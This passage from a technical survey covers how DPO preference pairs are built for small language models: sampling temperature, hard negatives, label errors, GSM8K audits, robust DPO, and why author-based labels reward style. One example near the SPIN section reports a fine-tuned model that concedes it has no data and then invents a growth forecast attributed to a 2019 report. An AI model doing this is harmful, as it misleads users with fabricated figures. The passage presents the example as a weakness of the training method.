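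The most direct test comes from Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*. They trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with three rounds of DPO on GSM8K problems. The chosen response was the gold solution or another correct one, and the rejected response was one of the following:

1. a chat reply to an unrelated prompt;
2. a response to a different GSM8K problem;
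3. a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 1;
4. a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose in that order. The last step changed only the temperature, since both kinds of rejected response were wrong answers to the right question. A model gives fairly high probability to the mistakes it makes at temperature 0.7, so they are more likely to turn up in normal use. However, these wrong answers came from the policy itself. A small model sampled at 0.7 produces its own most likely mistakes, which the policy may not share.

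The sampling temperature can also be too low. In a separate test on chat tasks, Jin and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helped down to about 1 for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Gemma-2-2B. Below that, the samples became so alike that training suffered. *InCo-DPO* (2025) likewise reports that at low temperatures the two responses in a pair are too similar and the model underfits, while high temperatures bring in tokens that the policy would not normally choose. In both studies, the two responses in a pair could be nearly identical because they came from similar samples. A gold rationale already differs from anything the small model writes, so for these pairs the drawbacks of a low temperature are mainly repeated errors and a lower yield.

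Temperature can also have little effect on the success rate. *Macro* (2026) concerns small edits to a text that change a classifier's prediction. Sampling candidates at temperatures of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 changed the share of successful edits by at most a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. Higher temperatures mainly made the ten candidates for each text more distinct.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues deliberately raise the sampling temperature to produce errors. They cut a correct solution at a random step and let the model continue from there until it reaches a wrong answer. Their model's accuracy holds steady up to temperature 1 and then drops, so temperatures above 1 make errors more likely. But a sudden jump to a high temperature sometimes produces garbled strings, so they start at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each new step, up to 1.4, which makes garbling less frequent.

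Mixing these pairs with ordinary DPO pairs worked better than using about the same number of ordinary pairs alone, whose responses were sampled at temperature 1. Three 7-billion-parameter models gained 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1 points from the mixture on GSM8K, and 2.0, 0.3 and 2.2 on the harder MATH benchmark. The responses sampled at higher temperatures also shared their opening steps with the chosen ones, which may matter more than the temperature.

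Other teams raise the sampling temperature when wrong answers run short. *Mars-PO* (2024), like Pang and colleagues, started at 0.8 and later raised the temperature, in its case to 1.2. The model also changed between rounds in both studies, so neither shows what the higher temperature did. There is less reason to raise the temperature with a small model. A temperature between about 0.7 and 1 is a sensible place to start. If that produces too few wrong answers, using a weaker model or drawing more samples may do less damage than raising the temperature further.

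### How wrong a rejected answer should be

Even among readable wrong answers, some are much closer to being right than others. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, give a warning about picking wrong answers at random. They turned multiple-choice questions from medical exams into open questions, with the correct option as the chosen response and one of the three wrong options, drawn at random, as the rejected one. They then counted exact matches with the correct answer on 500 test questions:

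| Policy | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

DPO did worse than SFT on the two stronger models and better on the weakest, Llama-3.2-3B. Tanna and Jindal think that a model learns little from arbitrary wrong options it can already rule out, but that they may still help a model that can't. For the two stronger models, the training loss fell almost to zero near step 400 before rising again, which fits this explanation. DPO's advantage on Llama-3.2-3B is not clear-cut, because DPO scored slightly below SFT (0.113 against 0.124) on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers.

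The experiment didn't include a model trained on near-miss answers for comparison, so it can't show that randomness caused the damage. Each DPO result comes from a single run. The experiment used the same DPO learning rate for all three models but a lower SFT rate for Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which DPO did worst. Exam writers usually design wrong options to tempt people, so these options were hardly random text.

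Lu, Zhu and Yu did compare the two. Their hard negatives are solutions that look right but contain a decisive flaw. In their printed example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets 10 percent off and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution has the correct total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original price of $12 from $20, so it gives his change as $8.00 instead of $9.20.

To find such cases, they score each solution on six kinds of error: drifting from the meaning of the reference steps, missing or unnecessary steps, steps out of order, contradictions, wrong formulas or calculations, and a wrong final answer. The weighted sum of these is a "wrongness" score. The notebook solution gets about 0.37, of which 0.25 comes from the final answer. They discard solutions with wrongness above 0.9 and several structural faults, and draw rejected responses from those scoring between 0.3 and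 0.7. This left about 10,000 pairs.

They trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs and, for comparison, on random pairs labelled only by final answer:

| Starting model | GSM8K: start / random / hard | MATH: start / random / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.9 / 72.6 / 74.2 | 55.3 / 54.5 / 57.2 |
| The same after SFT on mathematics | 76.3 / 77.1 / 80.1 | 65.2 / 64.1 / 67.1 |
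| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | 83.4 / 84.0 / 86.2 | 76.2 / 75.3 / 77.7 |

Hard negatives beat random ones in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Random pairs helped a little on GSM8K and slightly hurt performance on MATH. The results are averages over three or five runs, and the gaps are several times the spread between runs. But the method with hard negatives also weighted some pairs more than others and used stricter criteria for the chosen solutions, so some of the gain may not come from the rejected answers.

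These results favour near misses, but a rejected response can be too good. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew 200 chat responses per prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model and tried rejected responses from different points in the score distribution. With the best response as the chosen one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 43.1 percent when the rejected response was the worst, and 48.1 percent when it was two standard deviations below the mean, roughly the fifth worst of 200. The win rate was similar when the rejected response was at the mean (47.7 percent), but fell to 38.1 percent when it was one standard deviation above.

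Xiao, Ye and colleagues recommend rejecting a response whose reward is two standard deviations below the mean, though for this model any point between there and the mean works about as well. Rejecting the worst responses gave the lowest training loss, so a low loss did not indicate a better model. In practice, they recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five samples, however many more are available for the chosen side. The small-model recipe has no reward model to rank its wrong answers, but rejecting an ordinary sample drawn at a moderate temperature has a similar effect because it doesn't seek out the worst one.

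The analysis in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that once the chosen and rejected responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse helps little. That fits the flat stretch in the chat results, but not the consistent gains from hard negatives in mathematics. When the pairs use gold rationales, the chosen responses are already settled, so only the rejected ones are left to improve.

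## Errors in the labels

Labels based on who wrote each response are wrong whenever the small model is right or the gold rationale contains a mistake.

### Valid steps on the rejected side

Lahlou and colleagues print the three steps that the Llama chat model wrote for Natalia's problem, and one of them is valid. The gold rationale has "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May," while Llama wrote that she sold "48 clips in April, and half as many clips in May" and gave 24 as the result. DPO would make Llama's step less likely, even though it does the same calculation and arguably explains more by showing where the 48 comes from.

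The other two labels are right. "Natalia sold 24 clips in April" is false, because 24 is the figure for May. In place of the final answer, Llama repeated the wrong April figure and concluded that Natalia sold 24 clips in May. The May figure is correct, but it doesn't follow from the April figure, since half of 24 is 12. The step also never gives the total.

Valid steps are probably common among the rejected steps, though three examples can't establish an error rate. Suppose a small model solves 30 percent of problems. If problems average 4.57 steps, and the steps are equally hard and independent, the model must get about 77 percent of single steps right. Without a check, most of the rejected steps would then be valid.

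Lahlou and colleagues first tried a loss designed for mislabelled pairs, from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), but it didn't improve accuracy. They then randomised the digits in the small model's steps, which they report was essential for good results. Llama's valid step contains four digits, so randomising them would leave the step unchanged only once in 10,000 tries.

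Randomising digits also overwrites the small model's real mistakes. For example, it could turn "Natalia sold 24 clips in April", which mixes up two months, into "Natalia sold 57 clips in April", where the number is just random. A valid step with no digits stays valid unless the procedure drops it.

### Checking the final answer

For whole solutions, the final-answer check removes most of these label errors, but not all. Suppose the small model is right 30 percent of the time and the checker fails to recognise 5 percent of right answers. Out of 1,000 drafts, 300 are right. Rejecting every draft because the small model wrote it would make 30 percent of the labels wrong. The checker removes 285 of the right drafts, which leaves 715 rejected responses, of which 15, or 2.1 percent, are right.

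A better small model makes this worse. If $a$ is its accuracy and $q$ is the share of right answers that the checker misses, the share of rejected responses that are right is

$$\frac{aq}{(1-a)+aq}.$$

| Small model's accuracy | Rejected responses per 1,000 drafts | Right answers among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 715 | 15 | 2% |
| 60% | 430 | 30 | 7% |
| 80% | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| 95% | 98 | 48 | 49% |

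The same arithmetic applies to single problems. If the small model always solves a problem, the filter keeps only right answers that the checker marked wrong, so every pair from that problem is mislabelled. This is another reason not to keep sampling until a "wrong" answer turns up.

How often a checker misses a correct answer depends on the form of the answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to detect faulty model answers, compares parsed numbers for GSM8K. Its rule for the MATH benchmark accepts numerical equality only when both answers are plain numbers, and it misses some equivalent forms. For example, it might not match a decimal to the same value written as a fraction. Even on GSM8K, a checker that takes the last number in a response would extract 2, not 72, from "72 clips in 2 months".

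Checkers also mark some wrong answers as correct. *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (2024) reviewed 125 ChatGPT answers to questions derived from GSM8K that its parser had scored as correct, and found that 7 percent were wrong. This does little harm when the chosen response is always the gold rationale, because the filter only discards a wrong draft that could have been the rejected response. It matters more in recipes like Orca-Math, where drafts with matching answers become chosen responses.

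A correct label can still penalise good reasoning. In one problem that Cobbe and colleagues print, Jeff and Brad divide $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model calls Brad's share x and correctly works out that 5x = 100, but then writes x = 25, which gives Jeff the whole $100. The gold rationale gives Brad 100/5 = 20 dollars and Jeff 20 × 4 = 80, but doesn't explain where the 5 comes from. Training on this pair would lower the probability of the correct steps that do explain it.

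### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A draft can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had human raters check for major mistakes in each model's solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, all with correct final answers. Among versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, the share of solutions with at least one such mistake ranged from 3.4 to 19.8 percent, depending on how the researchers trained the model and selected its answers.

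These figures are rough. The 19.8 percent would fall to 7.9 percent if both raters had to agree on a mistake, and rise to 31.7 percent if one were enough. The models are also old, but the researchers picked each solution from 96 samples, by majority vote or with a reward model, so single drafts from a small model could easily be worse. At these rates, between 10 and 56 of the 285 drafts that the checker removed in the example above would contain faulty reasoning. Those drafts would have made valid rejected responses, but they become label errors if a recipe uses them as chosen responses.

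Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) try to catch flawed rationales with CREST, a method presented in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*. A model writes 16 rationales for each multiple-choice question, then uses each one to judge every answer option separately as correct or incorrect. A rationale that supports the right option but doesn't help to rule out the others gets a lower score. Lee and colleagues use the scores to filter the SFT data and to build some of the DPO pairs.

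The stricter SFT filter raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points over filtering by final answer alone in all six combinations of two models and three datasets. These gains were measured on multiple-choice reasoning questions, and GSM8K problems have no answer options to test.

For *Q-Reflector*, the developers sampled five yes-or-no verdicts, each with an explanation, on each of 880 phone actions. They paired correct verdicts with incorrect ones to get 559 pairs. They note that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation is a greater risk here than a correct answer with wrong reasoning is in GSM8K, because a blind guess is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question but hardly ever on a numerical one.

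### Errors in the gold rationales

Several audits have looked for errors in GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues based their estimate on a second round of checks by contractors on a subset of the problems. *KisMATH* (2025) examined test problems on which OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the reference answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) inspected every sampled question that at least one of several frontier models got wrong, which led to GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the test set. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used the GSM8K-Platinum annotations.

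| Audit | Problems | Faults found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | A subset of GSM8K | Contractors' answers disagree | 1.7% |
| *KisMATH* | 1,000 | 11 wrong answers, 9 ambiguous questions | 2.0% |
| Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 1 wrong answer, 26 badly written questions | 9.0% |
| GSM8K-Platinum labels in Truong and colleagues | 997 | 88 invalid questions | 8.8% |

The higher figures mostly reflect stricter standards for a good question. (Vendrow and colleagues report an error rate of 5 percent in their text, which is lower than their counts imply.) Clearly wrong reference answers are much rarer, at 0.3 percent in their sample and 1.1 percent in *KisMATH*. Both rates could be too low, since neither method finds an error when the models agree with the reference.

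The last three audits cover the test set, but DPO pairs come from the training set, which has similar faults. Lahlou and colleagues reproduce a training problem in which each van carries "28 students, 60 of which are boys". The rationale sensibly treats 60 as the total number of boys in all five vans.

When a question is ambiguous, a reasonable answer can end up on the rejected side. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a GSM8K problem in which "twice the cost" can be read two ways. The reference answer relies on the less natural reading, while 107 of 134 models chose the other one. The audit also traces some wrong reference answers to mistakes in the rationale.

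Filtering by final answer makes wrong gold answers more common among the pairs than among the problems. If the gold answer is wrong, nearly every draft fails the check, including the correct ones. Suppose 1.1 percent of problems have a wrong gold answer and the miss rate is 5 percent, as before. Those problems then supply about 1.5 percent of pairs if the small model is right 30 percent of the time, and 4.4 percent if it is right 80 percent of the time.

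Comparing answers also can't reveal a rationale that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. The annotation manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a test of whether models can find errors in solutions, warns that some reference solutions do this. No audit in the table reports how often it happens. AQuA-RAT is probably worse. Cobbe and colleagues cite a finding that about 30 percent of MathQA, a subset of AQuA-RAT meant to correct its mistakes, still has inconsistencies.

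Some of these errors take little work to find. A developer can run several strong models on the training problems and read the problems where the models disagree with the gold answer. Truong and colleagues instead use statistics from many models' results, for example to flag a question that otherwise strong models tend to get wrong. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the questions they flagged were flawed.

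### How a flipped label acts on the gradient

In a flipped pair, the better response is labelled rejected, so each update makes it less likely. This gets worse as training goes on because DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the response labelled chosen. If the policy has learned to favour right answers by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12. A flipped pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as large.

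If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random and the policy treats all pairs alike, the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This margin is about 3.8 with 2.1 percent of labels flipped and 0.85 with 30 percent. A policy that memorises individual pairs can exceed it, but then it also learns the wrong preference on the flipped pairs.

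Chowdhury and colleagues correct for a known flip rate. Writing $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, their robust loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

It subtracts some of the loss that the pair would have with its labels swapped. To see why this works, take a pair whose margin in the true order is $m$. Its label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaged over both cases, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, and the coefficient of $\ell(m)$ is

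$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}=1.$$

On average, the robust loss therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

In the gradient, the correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the swapped labels instead of subtracting it, which lowers every weight by $\varepsilon$. With 10 percent of labels flipped and a true margin of 2, the weights are:

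| Loss | Correctly labelled pair | Flipped pair | Average pull towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| Robust DPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

Robust DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on the flipped pair than DPO does, but its average pull of 0.12 is the same as DPO's on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 9 percent more pairs at a flip rate of 2.1 percent, and more than six times as many at 30 percent.

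One test of robust DPO trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with 40 percent of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Plain DPO scored 0.99 when trained on clean labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds plain DPO weak against flipped pairs. Its method reweights pairs using an extra parameter that may need tuning.

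These results depend on labels being flipped at random, but labelling by author produces a different kind of error. Random flips would sometimes record the small model's text as chosen, whereas under this recipe it is always rejected. For Natalia's problem, Llama's step and the gold step are both valid, so the pair is a tie rather than a flip, and no update should favour either side. Robust DPO increases the weight on that pair, so it pushes Llama's valid step down harder than plain DPO does. This may be why it didn't help Lahlou and colleagues.

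## What the loss rewards when the two sides have different authors

If the author of a response determines its label, one can work out exactly which policy minimises the DPO loss. That policy favours texts that the dataset's writers were more likely to produce than the small model was. A right answer earns a higher reward only because right answers are more common among the gold rationales.

### The best scorer guesses the author

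For a prompt $x$, let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the writers of the gold rationales produce the response $y$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the small model does. Each pair has one draw from $p$, the chosen response, and an independent draw from $q$, the rejected one. Now take a pair with texts $a$ and $b$ and hide the labels. Either the writers produced $a$ and the small model $b$, with probability $p(a)q(b)$, or it was the other way round, with probability $p(b)q(a)$. The chance that $a$ is the chosen response is therefore

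$$\frac{p(a)q(b)}{p(a)q(b)+p(b)q(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log p/q$ as the reward. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives it for pairs whose chosen responses come from the reference model. Nobody has compared the two texts for quality, so the "preference" is just the probability that the gold writers produced $a$ and the small model produced $b$.

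Next, suppose a scorer $s$ gives each response a number, and training minimises $-\log\sigma$ of the chosen score minus the rejected score. Write $t=s(a)-s(b)$, $A=p(a)q(b)$ and $B=p(b)q(a)$. The pairs made of $a$ and $b$ then contribute

$$A\log(1+e^{-t})+B\log(1+e^{t})$$

to the average loss. The slope of this expression is $(Be^t-A)/(1+e^t)$, which is zero at $t=\log(A/B)$. The only scorers that meet this condition for every pair of texts are

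$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is any constant for the prompt. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, prove this result. They also show that the lowest possible loss is $\log 2$ minus a measure of how different the two authors are. If the authors write identically, no scorer can get below $\log 2$, and if they never write the same text, the loss can approach zero.

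DPO's scorer is the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Setting it equal to $s^*$ gives the ideal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives a more general version for Bradley-Terry preferences. The relative probability of two responses is their ratio under the reference model, multiplied by the odds that the first is preferred in the data raised to the power $1/\beta$. When authorship determines the label, those odds are $A/B$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that the DPO optimum has no explicit formula for preferences in general, but one exists here because labels based on authorship fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

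Won and colleagues checked their version on artificial data. They chose a target policy, used it to build a distribution for the rejected responses, and trained on pairs labelled by source. DPO came closer to the target than four other preference losses. However, their policies were simple lists of probabilities, so the test is little evidence of how a language model generalises.

### SPIN as a special case

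Chen and colleagues proved their result for SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, which also takes its chosen responses from a dataset of reference answers. Its rejected responses come from the latest version of the model itself, $\pi_t$, which also serves as the reference model. In the notation used here, the loss for round $t+1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim p,\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

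This is the DPO loss with $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_t$. Putting that into the formula for the ideal policy gives their Theorem 5.4:

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\left(\frac{p}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$, $\pi_t$ cancels and the next policy is $p$. SPIN then has the same target as SFT. Although its loss looks like DPO's, Zeng and colleagues group it with methods for learning from demonstrations.

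SPIN stops at $p$ because a model that writes exactly like the dataset has $p/\pi_t=1$ for every response. Given any two texts, either one is then equally likely to be the chosen response and the other the rejected one. Swapping them changes the margin from $m$ to $-m$, and the two losses add up to at least $2\log 2$, with equality only at $m=0$, so no change to the policy can lower the average. This is part of Theorem 5.2, which also shows that if the model still differs from $p$, a change to the policy can lower the loss for some values of $\beta$.

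A fixed small model provides no such resting point. Even if SFT had worked perfectly, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}=p$, the ideal DPO policy would be

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;p\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the gold writers from the small model. A second round against the same small model would exaggerate it again. This could take the policy beyond the gold rationales in accuracy, which SPIN can't do at its resting point. It could equally produce a caricature of their style.

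SPIN doesn't necessarily reach its fixed point either. If each round minimized the loss exactly, it would multiply the difference in log-probability between the model and $p$ by $1-1/\beta$ (apart from a constant for each prompt). That shrinks the difference only if $\beta$ is above one half. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in all but the last of their four rounds, which makes the multiplier −9, so exact training would overshoot further each time. Their scores still improved steadily, presumably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop well short of the minimum.

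The software also differs from the theorem. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that the official code draws rejected responses from an even mix of the last two versions of the model but uses only the latest as the reference. If the latest version matched $p$ and the one before it didn't, the loss would still push the model away from responses typical of the older version. In their experiments, the mix nonetheless worked better than the latest version alone.

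*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem. When the model produces exactly the dataset's text, the two responses are identical, so the margin is zero under every policy and the pair provides no training signal. The paper adds a second comparison that favours the current model's responses over the initial model's. This comparison doesn't vanish as the model improves, but it puts a fixed, weaker author back on the rejected side.

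One of the printed SPIN examples shows that a model can copy the style of a reference answer without its restraint. The question is how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with growth in nearby towns. The reference answer admits to having no current data and recommends official sources. After three rounds, the model also opened by admitting that it had no recent data, but then forecast growth of 2.3 percent a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report. This is a single example, and the dataset's answers came from an OpenAI model, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human-annotated.

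### Correctness and style in numbers

The ratio $p/q$ reflects every difference between the two authors' responses, so a simplified example with only two features is easier to follow. Each response is either right or wrong, and its style is either gold-like or not. Suppose, using invented figures, that 98 percent of gold rationales are right and 95 percent are gold-like, while 10 percent of the small model's responses are right and 5 percent are gold-like. Suppose too that the two features are independent for each author and that nothing else in the text distinguishes the authors.

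| Response | Share of gold rationales | Share of small model's responses | $p/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, gold-like | 93.1% | 0.5% | 186 |
| Right, other style | 4.9% | 9.5% | 0.52 |
| Wrong, gold-like | 1.9% | 4.5% | 0.42 |
| Wrong, other style | 0.1% | 85.5% | 0.001 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A gold rationale has odds of 98 to 2, or 49, of being right, and the small model has odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Dividing 49 by 1/9 gives 441, so at $\beta=1$ the ideal policy's odds of being right are 441 times the reference model's. For style, the odds are 19 and 1/19, so the multiplier is 361.

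The two multipliers are nearly equal, so the best scorer weights style almost as heavily as correctness. If a right answer in another style were paired with a wrong answer in gold-like style, the scorer would give the right answer only a 55 percent chance of being the chosen response.

That matters for a policy with its own style. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a policy is right 55 percent of the time and gold-like 20 percent of the time, again independently. Right answers in its own style then make up 44 percent of its output, but only about 1 percent of the ideal policy's output at $\beta=1$. Nearly all of the ideal policy's output is right, but it rarely uses the style in which the original policy wrote most of its right answers.

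With $\beta=0.2$ the exponent is 5, so the multipliers become $441^5$, about 17 trillion, and $361^5$, about 6 trillion. No real training run gets close to these figures, but a low $\beta$ does magnify small differences. A habit found in 60 percent of gold rationales and 50 percent of the small model's responses has an odds ratio of only 1.5, yet the ideal policy would multiply the odds of that habit by 7.6.

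SFT changes the starting point. Suppose the reference model has learned to write like the gold rationales, so that it is gold-like 95 percent of the time, but is still right only 55 percent of the time. This roughly matches Lahlou and colleagues' SFT run, which barely changed accuracy on GSM8K. At $\beta=1$, the source of the rejected responses then makes this difference:

| Rejected responses from | Odds of being right multiplied by | Odds of gold-like style multiplied by | Ideal policy |
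|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model (SPIN) | 40 | 1 | 98% right, 95% gold-like |
| The small model | 441 | 361 | 99.8% right, 99.99% gold-like |

SPIN's own samples leave the odds of gold-like style unchanged for any $\beta$, because they are gold-like as often as the gold rationales are. The small model's samples multiply those odds by 361 regardless of how the reference model writes, since the reference model doesn't appear in $p/q$.

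The ideal policy is right slightly more often with the small model, so the small model looks like the better choice on these figures. But the ideal policy has learned both features completely, while a policy that stops training partway may have learned mostly one of them.

Won and colleagues also turn the formula around to ask where rejected responses should come from. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and the target is $\pi^*$, the rejected ones should come from

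$$q\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi^*}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose the target is right 90 percent of the time and writes just as the reference model does. With $\beta=0.2$, the ideal source of rejected responses is also gold-like 95 percent of the time, and it is right 45 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the reference model. The rejected responses should therefore come from a source that is only slightly less accurate than the reference model and otherwise writes the same way. Nobody can sample from this ideal distribution directly, because the target policy is unknown, but a small model that is right 10 percent of the time and rarely writes like the gold authors is far from it.

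### Two empty cells

In about 8 percent of the example's pairs, the responses differ only in correctness, and in about 10 percent they differ only in style. With enough data, a scorer could learn the value of each feature from these pairs.

Real texts offer many more clues to their authors. Suppose there are ten independent habits, each found in 70 percent of gold rationales and 30 percent of the small model's responses. Each one alone has an odds ratio of about 5.4. A response with all ten, compared with a response that has none, gets a factor of about 23 million, which dwarfs the 441 for correctness. With enough such habits, the text nearly always reveals who wrote it. Filter the small model's responses by final answer as well, and the data look like this:

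| Author | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gold writers | Chosen | Empty |
| Small model | Empty | Rejected |

Suppose a scorer gives $u$ points for being right and $v$ points for coming from a gold writer. Its margin is $u+v$ on every pair, so the loss depends only on the sum. The loss is therefore the same for a scorer that rewards only correctness ($u=6$, $v=0$), one that rewards only authorship ($u=0$, $v=6$), and one with $u=-2$ and $v=8$, which scores wrong answers above right ones by the same author. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

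Label errors put a few of the small model's right answers on the rejected side and a few faulty gold rationales on the chosen side. Both kinds of error favour the wrong explanation, because they fit the rule "prefer the gold writers" and contradict the rule "prefer right answers".

The preference pairs also contain none of the policy's own responses, right or wrong. *What Matters in Data for DPO* warns that when good responses of some kind are missing from the comparisons, the data may not determine their reward, and the DPO loss gives no direct signal to make them more likely. If the policy has its own way of solving problems, the missing responses include its own right answers.

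Some recipes add a combination of author and correctness that these pairs lack. The *Orca-Math* recipe includes the student model's right answers among the chosen responses, so the student's writing no longer reliably marks a response as rejected. Corrupting digits in the gold rationales produces wrong steps in the gold writers' wording.

### Why style tends to come first

Even if the data distinguish the features, as in the two-feature example, training may not learn both equally well. The table gives the lowest average loss that a scorer can reach there, depending on which features it uses:

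| Features in use | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Style only | 0.083 |
| Correctness only | 0.095 |
| Both | 0.014 |

A policy that learns only style gets 90 percent of the possible reduction in loss, so its training curve would look healthy even though it had learned no arithmetic.

Style is also likely to be easier to learn than correctness. The gold writers' habits vary little between problems, so an update that makes them more likely on Natalia's problem also makes them more likely on thousands of others, and these updates accumulate. Natalia's answer, 72, is wrong for almost every other problem. To favour correct answers on new problems, the policy has to do the calculation, whereas a pretrained model can already recognise phrasing and layout. Style also affects most of the tokens in a solution, while correctness may depend on a single digit.

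Once the policy has learned style, the gradient for learning anything else shrinks, which machine-learning researchers call gradient starvation. Most pairs then have a margin of about 5.9 from style alone, so DPO gives them a weight of 0.003 instead of the initial 0.5. Averaged over all pairs in the example, the gradient towards right answers falls to about a tenth of its original size, and most of what remains comes from the few pairs whose responses share a style.

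DPO tends to learn phrasing more readily than correctness from these pairs, but not always. A policy that is already good at arithmetic may use correctness as easily as phrasing. Running SFT first doesn't necessarily prevent DPO from learning phrasing. After SFT the policy rarely writes like the small model, but DPO can still widen the margin by making the small model's phrases even rarer.

### When the ideal margin is infinite

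The formula gives no finite reward for text that only one side would write. A gold rationale that the small model never produces has $q=0$ and an ideal reward of infinity. A small-model answer that the gold writers would never produce has $p=0$ and an ideal reward of minus infinity. The loss then approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches a minimum.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse the case where one of two responses always wins. Bradley-Terry can give a preference a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model has no effect on that policy.

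To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01, DPO needs a margin of 4.6. The probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has to grow by a factor of about 100 with $\beta=1$, or about 10 billion with $\beta=0.2$. A higher $\beta$ therefore reaches the same loss with a smaller change in the policy, but the margin keeps growing if training continues.

A small sample can create the same problem even when the true preferences are uncertain. If people prefer one response 80 percent of the time but the dataset records a single comparison, the observed rate may well be 100 percent. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about datasets with one recorded comparison per prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the older method, with its separate reward model, is less affected because regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting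 such data exactly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

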